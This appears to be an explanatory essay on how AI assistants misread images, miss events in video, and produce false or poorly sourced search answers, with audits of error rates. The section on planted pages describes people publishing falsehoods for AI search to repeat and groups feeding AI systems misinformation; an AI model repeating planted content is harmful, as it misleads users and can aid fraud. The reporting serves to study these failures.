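A typical model divides an image into small squares and converts each one into numbers, which it processes together with the text of the request. This works well for recognising objects, but reading a chart also requires measurement. If the vertical axis of an unemployment chart starts at 4.0%, a bar at 4.2% is twice as tall as a bar at 4.1%. A model, like a person, might compare the heights and report that unemployment had doubled, when it rose by a tenth of a percentage point. A model can also match a line to the wrong entry in the legend, or take a value from the neighbouring year.

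Expectations from the surrounding text can also affect how a model describes an image. In *COHERENCE* (2026), a test in which models match images to their places in an article, one model put a picture of a bird at the end of a story, where the mood called for distress. It justified the choice by saying the bird had a "sad or concerned expression", although the expression was neutral.

The most serious errors AI assistants make about news photographs concern the place and date. The picture often doesn't show either, so an assistant may answer based on a similar famous photograph in its training data, even if the new picture shows something that happened yesterday.

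In August 2025, people on X asked its chatbot, Grok, about a photograph of an emaciated girl in her mother's arms. Omar al-Qattaa had taken it in Gaza City on 2 August for the news agency AFP, and the girl was nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas. Grok answered that the picture showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018. AFP (2025) reported in *Grok, is that Gaza?* that the chatbot eventually acknowledged its error when users challenged it, but gave the Yemen answer again the next day. Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the photograph, was accused of spreading disinformation because of Grok's answer, even though the photograph was genuine.

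We can't tell from a single case how often this happens. But it does show that a correction in one conversation may not protect the next person who asks, because it doesn't normally change the model.

### Moments that fall between frames

A ten-minute video at 30 frames per second consists of 18,000 still images. Processing all of them would be slow and expensive, so most systems give the model a sample. In one condition of *ProactEgoMem* (2026), a test with video from wearable cameras, models answered questions from 40 frames spaced evenly over the clip. In a ten-minute video, that would be one frame every 15 seconds, and a one-second event would have a 1-in-15 chance of being captured at all. If a collision happened between two frames, the first might show a car approaching a junction and the second might show two people talking beside it. Neither image would show the collision, and the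 soundtrack would help only if someone mentioned it or the system analysed the noise.

Other systems search in two stages. They scan the whole video quickly to find promising stretches, then examine those more closely. *AgenticConflictLens* (2026) applies this method to traffic footage. In one five-minute video, the first stage picked out a 30-second stretch, and the second correctly narrowed a conflict between a truck and a cyclist to about ten seconds of that stretch. In another case, the system missed a conflict between a turning car and a cyclist because the evidence of the cyclist was weak in the first pass. The second stage correctly found no conflict in the stretch it examined, but that stretch did not include the five seconds in which the conflict occurred.

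### The missing collision

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, studied how AI systems summarise a short video and how an error in a summary affects people who have watched the video. They used two almost identical 25-second animations in which a red car approaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and meets the driver. The only meaningful difference is the road sign, which is a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign (the American give-way sign) in the other.

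The researchers had OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarize every clip five times, producing 20 summaries in all. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that the prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. One stated that the pedestrian did not enter the road.

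According to Khusainov's Russian account of the study, *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), the researchers had listed 19 central details of the event in advance. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of these details, or about ten. Thirteen of the 20 summaries got at least one central detail wrong, and 12 added material not in the clip, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles. Each summary contained between seven and 21 errors.

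300 words is plenty to describe 25 seconds of video, so lack of space can't explain the omissions. The minimum length may have encouraged padding. Sparse sampling could explain why a system missed the moment of impact, but one frame per second would still yield 25 images, some of which would probably show the pedestrian on the ground. Or the models may have received the relevant frames and failed to connect them. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

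The test shows that a widely available system can fail at a seemingly easy task, but one animated event can't show how often such systems fail with news footage or lectures. Although 19 of the 20 summaries missed the collision, each model summarised essentially the same event ten times, so anything about the clip that made a model miss it once was likely to do so again. The result is closer to one trial of each model than to 20 independent trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is also a small, inexpensive model, although ChatGPT-5.5 was much newer.

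The second part of the study tested memory. Khusainov reports that 360 US adults began the experiment, 331 finished it, and the analysis included 328. Each participant watched one of the two clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and then answered 12 two-choice questions about the original video. One question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign.

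The researchers made all the summaries by editing a text that ChatGPT had written. Some participants read a summary that named the sign they had seen, and others read one that named the wrong sign. The researchers also told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had.

Among participants who read an accurate summary, 83.6% identified the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. The label made no significant difference. After a misleading summary, 46.3% answered correctly if they thought an AI had written it and 43.4% if they thought a person had. People who trusted AI less, or used chatbots less, were not significantly less likely to be misled. Participants answered an average of 91.4% of the other 11 questions correctly, so they had not simply forgotten the video.

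Psychologists have known of this "misinformation effect" for decades. SmarterArticles describes experiments that Loftus, Miller and Burns published in 1978. In them, 1,242 people saw slides of an accident, and some then received false information about the same two kinds of road sign. The false information had a larger effect when people received it just before the memory test than when they received it just after the slides. Participants in the new experiment also read the summary just before the test, so the result may overstate the effect of a summary read days earlier.

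If about half of the 328 participants read the misleading version, 44.8% is too close to 50% to rule out chance, although SmarterArticles describes it as worse than a coin toss. The gap of almost 39 percentage points between the groups is much stronger evidence, but part of it may exist because the accurate summary helped people, not because the misleading one harmed them. The comparison has no group whose summary left out the sign, so we don't know how many people would have remembered it unaided. The experiment also can't fully separate altered memories from reliance on the text, because someone who never noticed the sign would sensibly choose the one in the summary.

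The two parts of the study also concern different errors. In the first part, the most common failure was omission, and the most striking was the missing collision. SmarterArticles nonetheless argues that this part showed errors like the false road sign to be routine. Someone who had watched the clip would probably notice the missing collision, but a wrong sign is a small, plausible change that is easier to accept. The experiment gives strong evidence of what such a change can do once it is in a summary, but not of how often AI systems make one.

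Even so, these participants should have been better able than most readers to catch the error, because they had seen the event themselves. Someone who reads a summary instead of watching the video has no memory to compare it with. But the participants couldn't replay the clip and had little at stake. Police officers have much more at stake, and in several US states they already file reports that software has drafted from body-camera audio. Eiger told Neuroscience News she was concerned that police departments may be using video summaries without rigorous testing (*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory*, 2026). An officer who checks a drafted report against memory may end up remembering the draft's version, but replaying the footage would still expose the error.

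## How an answer with sources can still be false

In most of the cases so far, someone gave the system a document, recording or picture to summarise. AI search has to find its sources first, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose someone types "harbour museum free entry". A typical system then works through six steps:

1. It rewrites the query as one or more searches, such as "Harbour Museum admission charges" and "Harbour Museum free days".
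2. A search engine looks these up in its index of the web and fetches pages that might help.
3. The system ranks the pages and keeps a few.
4. The software adds text from those pages to the model's input, along with the question, for the model to read.
5. The model merges what it has read into a single piece of prose.
6. The system attaches links to the pages that are supposed to support each statement.

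Outsiders see only the query, the finished answer and the links, so working out which step caused an error usually involves some guesswork. Repeating the search may not help. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, Google can answer a query correctly and then get the same query wrong seconds later.

### From the query to the pages

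A query often leaves out something the answer depends on. In September 2026, a woman in Kodiak, Alaska, searched for "Alaska snipe season", and the AI Overview gave the opening date as 1 September. That is true in some parts of Alaska but not in Kodiak. She shot three snipe, began to suspect she had broken the law, and turned herself in to a wildlife officer. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Woman Calls Police on Herself* that the officer's own search produced a similar answer. The system could have searched for the dates in each region or asked where she planned to hunt. It may also have found the regional dates, and the model may have left out the regions when it wrote the answer.

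Searching for sources fails when nobody has published a good page on the question. In May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, people asked it how many rocks they should eat. Toniolo (2026), in *Affidarsi ai risultati dell'IA per le ricerche su Google*, recalls that Google cited a Berkeley geologist's advice to eat one small rock a day. The advice came from the satirical website The Onion. Google explained in its blog post *AI Overviews* that practically no one had asked the question before and that hardly any web pages addressed it seriously, which it called a "data void". A company that makes geological software had republished the satire on its website, where it was probably harder to recognise as a joke.

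An AI answer can also rely on an old page when a current one is available. In late 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a headline about the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when he had died. The answer in the AI Overview was that there were "no credible reports" of Hogan's death, although he had died that July. Just below it, Google showed a Daily Mail article about the death. The model may have relied on older pages, or on training data from when Hogan was alive. Older pages would have been correct when they were published, so checking the answer against them would not have revealed the error.

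Google's advice to put glue on pizza came from a poor choice among the available pages. In 2024, someone asked how to stop cheese sliding off a pizza, and Google suggested mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" (Fortune, 2024). 404 Media traced the idea to an 11-year-old Reddit comment. Serious advice about pizza is plentiful, so this was not a data void. The comment addressed the exact problem in the query, which may have helped it rank highly, and its wording didn't show that it was a joke. Google acknowledged that its answers had drawn on sarcastic forum posts, and said it had limited its use of satire and of posts by ordinary users.

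AI search tools still have trouble choosing reliable sources. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, an assessment of Google's AI features, found that they treated forums and social media posts as equal in authority to medical institutions. Chatbots can also direct shoppers to risky sites, such as ones that impersonate real shops. The company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 15% of Perplexity's answers included a risky site, compared with 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included such a site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and only 9% warned against it. The questions covered small brands and regional websites, where problems were more common, so the rates may be lower for shopping questions in general.

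### From the pages to the answer

A model can misread a page even when the system has found the right one. Someone asked Google what year the Classical Music Hall of Fame inducted the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. The AI Overview linked to the organisation's website, which listed Ma among 165 inductees since 1998. But according to the answer, there was no record of his induction. The model may have overlooked one name in a long list. Or it may never have received the name, because many systems split pages into passages and give the model only those that seem most relevant.

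Other misreadings change only a word or two. Xu and colleagues describe an AI Overview that stated that Artemis II, a crewed NASA mission, orbits the Moon. According to the cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit.

When a model combines several pages, it can produce a false statement from true ones. In August 2026, a German doctor learned that Google's AI Mode was displaying false claims about him when someone searched for his name and the German word for a suspension from duties. He had recently left his post as a professor at a university hospital. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the answer attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but the company declined to act. On 24 September, the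 Regional Court of Aachen issued an emergency order requiring Google to stop displaying the false statements. Google can still challenge the order.

Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer*, explains how AI search can confuse two people. The search engine fetches pages that match a name or related details, such as a profession, a city or a recent event. If two people share enough of these details, the results may include pages about both, and the model may write about them as one person. Microsoft's Copilot made this kind of mistake in 2024, when it accused a court reporter in Germany of crimes he had written about, because his byline appeared next to them. A Munich court dealt with a similar confusion between two publishers and other companies. An ordinary list of links shows the pages separately, so readers can work out which person each one is about.

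The final step can go wrong by attaching a link to a claim that the page doesn't make. Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as the year in which Bob Marley's home in Jamaica became a museum. It opened on 11 May 1986. The answer had three links:

- a Facebook page where Marley's daughter had posted photographs of a visit, without an opening date;
- a travel blog that gave only inexact information about the opening;
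- a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987.

Some systems have the model insert links as it writes, while others match sentences to pages afterwards. Both methods find a page on the right subject more easily than one that supports the exact claim. All three pages were about the museum, so the links would have looked reasonable to anyone who didn't open them.

### Errors passed on and errors added

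The system copied some of these errors from web pages and added others when the pages were correct.

| AI answer | What the pages contained | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Put glue in pizza sauce | The same advice, as a joke | Mostly passed on |
| The Marley museum opened in 1987 | Both 1986 and 1987 | Passed on |
| There is no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction | His name in the list of inductees | Added |
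| The doctor has a criminal conviction | Another man's conviction | Added |

Jokes don't fit neatly into either category. The Reddit user who wrote the comment about glue wasn't seriously recommending it. By presenting the comment as advice, the system added the claim that it was good advice. Comparing only the sentences wouldn't reveal this error, because the answer agrees with its source.

The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reported that, after the Munich ruling, Google said AI Overviews are designed to "reflect" information on the web. That fairly describes the glue answer, but not the answer about the doctor in the Aachen case. According to Forrester, none of its sources connected him with the other man's conviction.

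The two kinds of error need different remedies. Choosing more reliable pages reduces the errors a system passes on, but it does little to stop a model from misreading good pages or combining them wrongly. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sites AI Overviews cited was largely independent of whether the claims agreed with those sites. Links help readers catch errors the model adds more than errors it passes on. Anyone who opened the Hall of Fame's website could find Ma's name, but someone who opened a page with a false statement would see it again and might believe it more.

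### Pages planted for AI search to repeat

AI systems can pass on errors from their sources, and people can exploit this by publishing a falsehood and waiting for a system to find it. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, wrote a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and named himself the winner. When he searched Google a day later for the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, it ranked him first and cited his victory.

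Researchers tried the same approach more systematically in 2026. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that they posted about an invented concept on websites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. A plausible explanation is that no other page discussed the invented concept, just as no other page discussed the invented championship. AI search tools are less likely to choose a single false page when a subject has thousands of good ones.

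Some groups plant falsehoods to damage AI systems. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community of 46,000 followers that discusses ways to feed AI systems misinformation. Such groups once got the AI summary of the search engine DuckDuckGo to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A great many web pages cover Trump, so competition from other pages doesn't always protect a well-covered subject from planted falsehoods.

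Google told the New York Times that its protections block the overwhelming majority of spam and that most of these examples involve searches people wouldn't really make. The second point is reasonable for hot dogs, but people do search for other people and companies. US prosecutors have charged an Oregon man with posing as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, to defraud women he met through dating apps. The FBI alleges that he and an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. According to court documents quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026), some of the women became suspicious and looked him up, but his false social media profiles led search engines and AI to "occasionally" confirm that he was a real player. He also posted a screenshot of an AI Overview that described him as one. The documents don't give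 the number of women who saw or relied on such an answer.

A false page can have the same effect even if nobody aimed it at AI search. Techdirt's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), a reprint of an article by the ProPublica reporter Justin Elliott, describes a Texas company whose website listed 850 employees and six oil-storage sites around the world. The company was legally registered, but its phone numbers were dead and Elliott could find no trace of its executives. The site appeared to come from a $2.99-a-month AI website builder. Google's AI Overview still described the company as real and named it as a notable winner of an award that the company claimed on its website. Elliott and his colleagues found the problem by calling the numbers and inspecting the site's code and registration, which few people would do.

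### How the wording of a query changes the answer

The assumptions in a question can also make an answer misleading. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian centre for research on automated decision-making, studied this with two conspiracy theories. One claims that the trails behind aircraft, which believers call "chemtrails", are part of a large programme to alter the weather or climate. The other is about "15-minute cities", an approach to urban planning in which people live close to shops, schools and other services. It claims that a global elite is using this approach to monitor and control residents.

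For each topic, the researchers wrote general queries and queries that reflected conspiratorial beliefs, using examples from public forums and Google Trends. An earlier stage of the project focused on weather modification. Kasianenko, Gardam and colleagues based longer, conversational queries on forum posts by believers (*Searching for the Truth?*, 2025).

For a week in January 2026, the researchers collected the first page of Google results. They compared the AI Overviews, the sources they linked to and the ordinary search results across both topics and both kinds of query. They also checked whether the AI Overviews debunked the conspiracy theories or presented their false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026) reproduces an article about the results by three of the researchers, Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa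 and Caroline Gardam.

Queries that reflected conspiratorial beliefs produced notably different AI Overviews, especially when the query used a loaded term, as in "15 minute city segregation". Most answers to such queries debunked the theory, but often they just called it misinformation without explaining why it was wrong. AI Overviews on chemtrails very rarely mentioned the conspiracy theory, but 12.5% of those on 15-minute cities presented false conspiracy claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

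One example was the answer to "15 minute cities versus smart cities control". It described how a 15-minute city could use smart technology, then added that critics focus on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". The problem is the framing, which places a conspiracy theory about planning alongside an ordinary debate about technology. Nothing in the passage is plainly false, though. Surveillance is a reasonable concern about smart-city technology, and another researcher might have classified the answer differently.

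The 12.5% figure applies to queries that the researchers devised, so it isn't an estimate of what the public sees. The difference between the two topics is more informative, and may be due to how long each theory has been around. Chemtrails have been a well-known conspiracy theory since the 1990s, and Google demoted problematic results after researchers criticised it in 2015. The theory about 15-minute cities is newer, so there may be fewer pages that refute it and fewer specific safeguards. However, two topics are too few to rule out other explanations.

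AI Overviews also seem to have changed, or to depend heavily on which queries are used. *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations* (Bruns, 2025), a summary of a talk about the project's chemtrails research, reports that in November 2025 AI Overviews usually didn't explicitly challenge conspiratorial beliefs. Some searches for "fake clouds" produced general answers about geoengineering, which is a real field of research. Someone who believed in chemtrails could take such an answer as confirmation, even if every sentence in it was true.

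The conspiratorial queries also returned ordinary search results that linked to YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories. Google responded to the study by saying that AI Overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". This helps explain the findings, because a query that contains "segregation" or "control" will tend to match pages that use those words, and many of those pages may be written by people who share the searcher's assumptions.

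### Whether retrieval cures hallucination

In its 2024 blog post, Google argued that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate in the way that other language-model products might, because they show only information that "is backed up by top web results". The general argument is that retrieval cures hallucination because every claim can be traced to a page. For this to guarantee a true answer that readers can check, four premises must hold:

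1. The system finds the right page.
2. The page is true, and still up to date.
3. The model reads the page correctly.
4. The link leads to the page that supports the claim.

Each of these premises fails in practice. Premise 1 failed for the question about rocks because no good page existed, and for Hogan's death even though Google displayed a suitable page. The fictional oil company shows that premise 2 can fail, and the answer about Yo-Yo Ma shows that premise 3 can. Premise 4 failed for the Marley links, and it can fail even when the answer is right. An audit by the AI start-up Oumi for the New York Times found that more than half of the correct AI Overviews linked to pages that didn't fully support them.

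Even small failure rates add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise holds for 95% of claims, independently of the others. The first three would then all hold for about 86% of claims, and all four for about 81%. The remaining claims would not all be false, since a model can sometimes give the right answer despite a bad page, but the system could no longer guarantee that they were true.

An answer that combines several pages could be false even if all four premises held for every page. In the Aachen case, each page could have been true, relevant and correctly read on its own. The error came from treating two men as one, so the argument also needs a premise that the system combines its sources correctly.

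Not every claim can be traced to a page. "There is no record of Ma's induction" and "there are no credible reports of Hogan's death" are claims about what a search failed to find. A complete and current list may support such a claim, but a page that doesn't mention the event can't show that it never happened. Without such a list, the system would have to search thoroughly enough to find a record if one existed.

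Part of the disagreement is about the word "hallucinate". Google used it to mean making things up, and attributed most errors in AI Overviews to misunderstood queries, misread pages or a lack of good information. The pizza answer was a hallucination only under a broader definition that covers any plausible falsehood. Google's narrower definition is useful to engineers looking for the cause of an error, but people who act on a false answer are misled whatever caused it.

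Retrieval still helps, partly because it gives the company and its users sources to check an answer against. The Aachen court concluded that Google could easily have checked the statements about the doctor. It found that the company would have learned the statements were false if it had entered his objections into its own AI.

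## How often the errors occur

Published failure rates for AI answers range from under 3% to over 80%, mostly because researchers count different things. Some count whole answers and others count single claims, and the faults they look for include false statements, missing links and a lack of context. Premise 1 concerns only statements that are false or absent from their sources. Three large audits provide the best evidence on how common these statements are, although none measures exactly that.

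### Journalists' ratings of answers about the news

In the BBC-led EBU study of AI assistants, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Unlike the questions in tests that use state propaganda, they weren't chosen to trip up the assistants.

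271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which assistant had written each one. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, whether it added a slant that the source lacked, and whether it gave a non-expert enough context. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it "could materially mislead the reader". Including minor problems, 81% of the answers had at least one. The table shows the significant problems.

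| Answers with a significant issue | All four | Gemini | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 45% | 76% | 36% | 37% | 30% |
| With sourcing | 31% | 72% | 24% | 15% | 15% |

Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers. Outdated information was one of the most common causes. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer.

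Fourteen percent of answers gave too little context, and some of these also had other problems. For example, ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024. According to the source, scientists had recorded 219 events but investigated only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. The answer therefore implied a share of about 11% instead of 86%.

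The EBU's press release for the study, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstates the result by adding "45% of the time" in its full title. An answer can have a significant sourcing issue simply because it has no links, which makes it hard to check but not necessarily false. However, the sourcing category also includes statements that the cited page doesn't support, and these do count under premise 1. The rate that matters for premise 1 is therefore probably between 20% and 45%.

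Gemini also raises the overall share of answers with a significant issue, which would have been about 34% without it. Its accuracy was similar to that of the other three, which each had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers, but 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page.

Part of Gemini's problem may come from the test. The broadcasters began each prompt with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited information to the broadcaster, with a phrase like "according to RTVE", but linked to a different site or gave no link. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The researchers suggest that Gemini may have been responding to the instruction, which most people wouldn't include in a question about the news.

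The raters worked for organisations with a stake in the result, since the EBU wants AI companies to give publishers more control over the use of their work. Hiding the assistants' names kept raters from favouring any of the four, but it couldn't prevent a general bias against AI. Nobody rated the broadcasters' own articles by the same criteria, so we don't know how many of them would have had a significant issue.

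Other features of the study probably made the assistants look better. Project teams rechecked every significant issue journalists reported, which would remove unjustified complaints but not add faults the journalists had missed. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their websites but lifted these blocks for the test.

The error rate also depended heavily on the question. 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Because there were only 30 questions, a slightly different list could have moved the overall rate by several percentage points, even though the number of answers was large.

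### Changes since the first BBC study

Elliott tested the same four assistants for the BBC in December 2024 (*Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, 2025). Tobitt reports that 51% of the answers had a significant issue (*Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, 2025). The rate was above 60% for Gemini and just above 40% for Perplexity. About nine in ten answers had at least a minor issue.

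The 51% and the later 45% are not comparable, because only the second study covered other countries and languages. The EBU researchers also compared the BBC's ratings alone, in which the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The samples were 362 and 237 answers, so a fall of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. Significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

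Two differences between the rounds complicate the comparison. The first round used paid versions of at least three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which suggests the real improvement may have been larger. But the organisers of the second round had to settle the questions further in advance, so it included fewer developing stories, which assistants handle badly.

The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't appear to have published another round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures in July 2026. During the test, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. Both models are now several generations old, so the 45% figure describes versions that few people still use. Newer audits have looked at other faults.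 *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes three in which chatbots could get the facts right but fail on context and judgement.

### AI Overviews on factual questions

The EBU study left out AI Overviews because Google often didn't show one for questions about current news. The New York Times commissioned the start-up Oumi to test AI Overviews on a different kind of question. Oumi searched Google for the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

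The Star's reprint of the newspaper's article reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these rates gives the share of all answers in each category:

| Share of all answers | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported by the links | 54% | 40% |
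| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Readers in February were more likely to get a correct answer but less likely to be able to confirm it from the links. Oumi's figures don't explain why support fell. Gemini 3 may have relied more on what it learned in training, or it may have written longer answers with more details that needed support.

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the newspaper that the study "has serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and doesn't reflect what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had already got wrong, and designed it for models without internet access. Oumi also checked the answers with its own AI model, HallOumi, which can make mistakes.

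The first objection could matter a lot when the error rate is this low. If 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong, for example, up to a third of the 9% could be correct answers that Oumi marked as errors. But the same faulty references would have affected both rounds, so they can't easily explain the improvement.

Error rates on SimpleQA could be higher or lower than in ordinary searches. One question asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, and Google found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. Few people search for anything so obscure, and errors are probably rarer on common questions. However, every SimpleQA question has a short, settled answer, so the test excludes breaking news and disputed subjects, where errors may be more common.

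Google published a test in which Gemini 3, working without a search engine, gave incorrect information 28% of the time. Google said AI Overviews were more accurate because they draw on search results. Oumi's 9% error rate is consistent with that claim, although the two tests may have used different questions.

### Claims checked against the cited pages

Xu and colleagues examined AI Overviews in more detail and on more popular subjects. Of the Overviews that their trending queries produced, 7,491 could be checked. They had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, divide each one into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that someone can check alone. The same model then compared each claim with the text of every page the Overview cited. The results for the 98,020 claims were:

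| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Absent from the cited pages | 7.0% |

The last three categories make up the 11.0% that the researchers treat as unsupported. This figure measures faithfulness to the cited pages rather than factuality, so an unsupported claim can still be true. For example, one Overview stated that tickets for the 2026 Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticket website. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, but it may still have been selling tickets.

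Two people checked samples of the model's work. They agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts, and in the other two the model had rated the Overview's claim as better supported than it was. When dividing the text into claims, the model missed about one in six of the facts in a sample of 100 Overviews, and any unsupported statement among those facts would not have been counted.

The instructions to the model also excluded advice and recommendations, so "Mix glue into the sauce" would not have counted as a claim. This matters most for subjects such as health, where a recommendation may be the part of the answer people act on.

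The researchers discuss two problems that probably make the 11.0% too high. First, their software didn't read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and other social platforms, which Overviews often cite. Of the claims that a cited page contradicted or that no cited page mentioned, 59.9% were in Overviews that cited at least one such platform. If the missing pages supported all those claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, especially for the claims that another cited page contradicted.

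The second problem is live data. An Overview may correctly report that it is 14 degrees, but the temperature on the weather page has changed by the time the software reads it, hours or days later. In the "Climate" category, which consists mostly of weather searches, only 48.2% of claims appeared to be supported. Searches about school closures caused similar trouble in the "Jobs & Education" category, where support rose from 76.9% to 87.7% once the researchers removed these searches.

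After these corrections, health had the highest rate at 94.8%, followed by politics at 93.7% and science at 91.8%. Every category except climate was at least 85.9%. The researchers suggest that Google may apply stricter standards to subjects where errors can do serious harm. The health result is encouraging, but it comes from only 74 Overviews, and excluding advice may have removed some of the riskiest statements.

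### The credibility of the cited sites

Xu and colleagues also compared the sites that AI Overviews cited with those in the ordinary results for the same searches. They used a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines ratings by experts and members of the public. Reuters scores 1.0, for example, and Facebook about 0.41. The cited sites averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for the whole first page of results. Social platforms accounted for 14.2% of the Overviews' links and 49.9% of the links on the first page.

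This advantage depends on how far down the page someone would have read. The first ordinary result averaged 0.777 for credibility, compared with 0.740 for the sites cited in the matching Overviews. The top three results also averaged slightly higher, and the Overviews scored higher only when the comparison extended to the tenth result. A person who normally opens the first link would therefore not get more credible sites from the Overview. The scores cover only about 60% of the Overviews' links and less than half of the ordinary ones.

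Facebook was the second most cited site in Oumi's audit, but AI Overviews spread their links over thousands of sites, so even a highly ranked site can have a small share. In the sample of trending searches, Facebook ranked third with only 3.7% of the links. Oumi found that correct Overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time and incorrect ones 7%, a gap too small to explain much of the error rate.

### Whether unsupported claims cluster

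An 11% rate per claim doesn't tell us how many Overviews contain an unsupported claim. The average Overview had about 13 claims. If each had an independent 89% chance of being supported, the chance that all 13 were supported would be

0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

In fact, 41.9% of the Overviews were fully supported, nearly twice as many. This suggests that some Overviews have several unsupported claims and many have none.

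Overviews also vary in length, which explains part of the difference. Suppose half had six claims and half had 20, which still averages 13. If errors were independent, about 50% of the short ones and 10% of the long ones would be fully supported. That is 30% overall, which is well above 22% but still short of 41.9%.

The worst Overviews provide stronger evidence that errors cluster. In 205 of the 7,491, fewer than half of the claims were supported. If every Overview had 13 claims and errors were independent, we would expect only one or two such Overviews. Weather searches probably account for some of the 205, because an outdated page can make a whole forecast look unsupported. But genuine errors would also cluster, because if the system fetches the wrong page or confuses two people, most of what it writes will be wrong.

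For a given rate per claim, clustering means that fewer readers encounter an unsupported claim, but those who do may encounter several at once. It also makes the 89% average less useful to a reader, because the Overview they are reading is likely to be either better or much worse than that.

### Why the figures differ

The three audits appear to disagree by a wide margin, but they counted different things:

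| Audit | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| EBU | Assistant's answer with any significant issue | 45% |
| EBU | Assistant's answer with a significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| Oumi | AI Overview that gave a wrong answer | 9% |
| Oumi | Correct AI Overview that its links didn't fully support | 56% |
| Xu and colleagues | Single claim that the cited pages didn't support | 11.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Single claim that a cited page contradicted | 2.7% |

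The largest apparent conflict is between Oumi's 56% and the 11.0%, since both concern whether links support what AI Overviews state. Most of the gap arises because Oumi's figure is a share of answers and the 11.0% is a share of claims. If 41.9% of Overviews were fully supported, the other 58.1% had at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's figure. The match may be partly luck, because the questions were different and Oumi's 56% covers only correct answers. Even so, the same product can have a low rate of unsupported claims and a high rate of answers that contain at least one.

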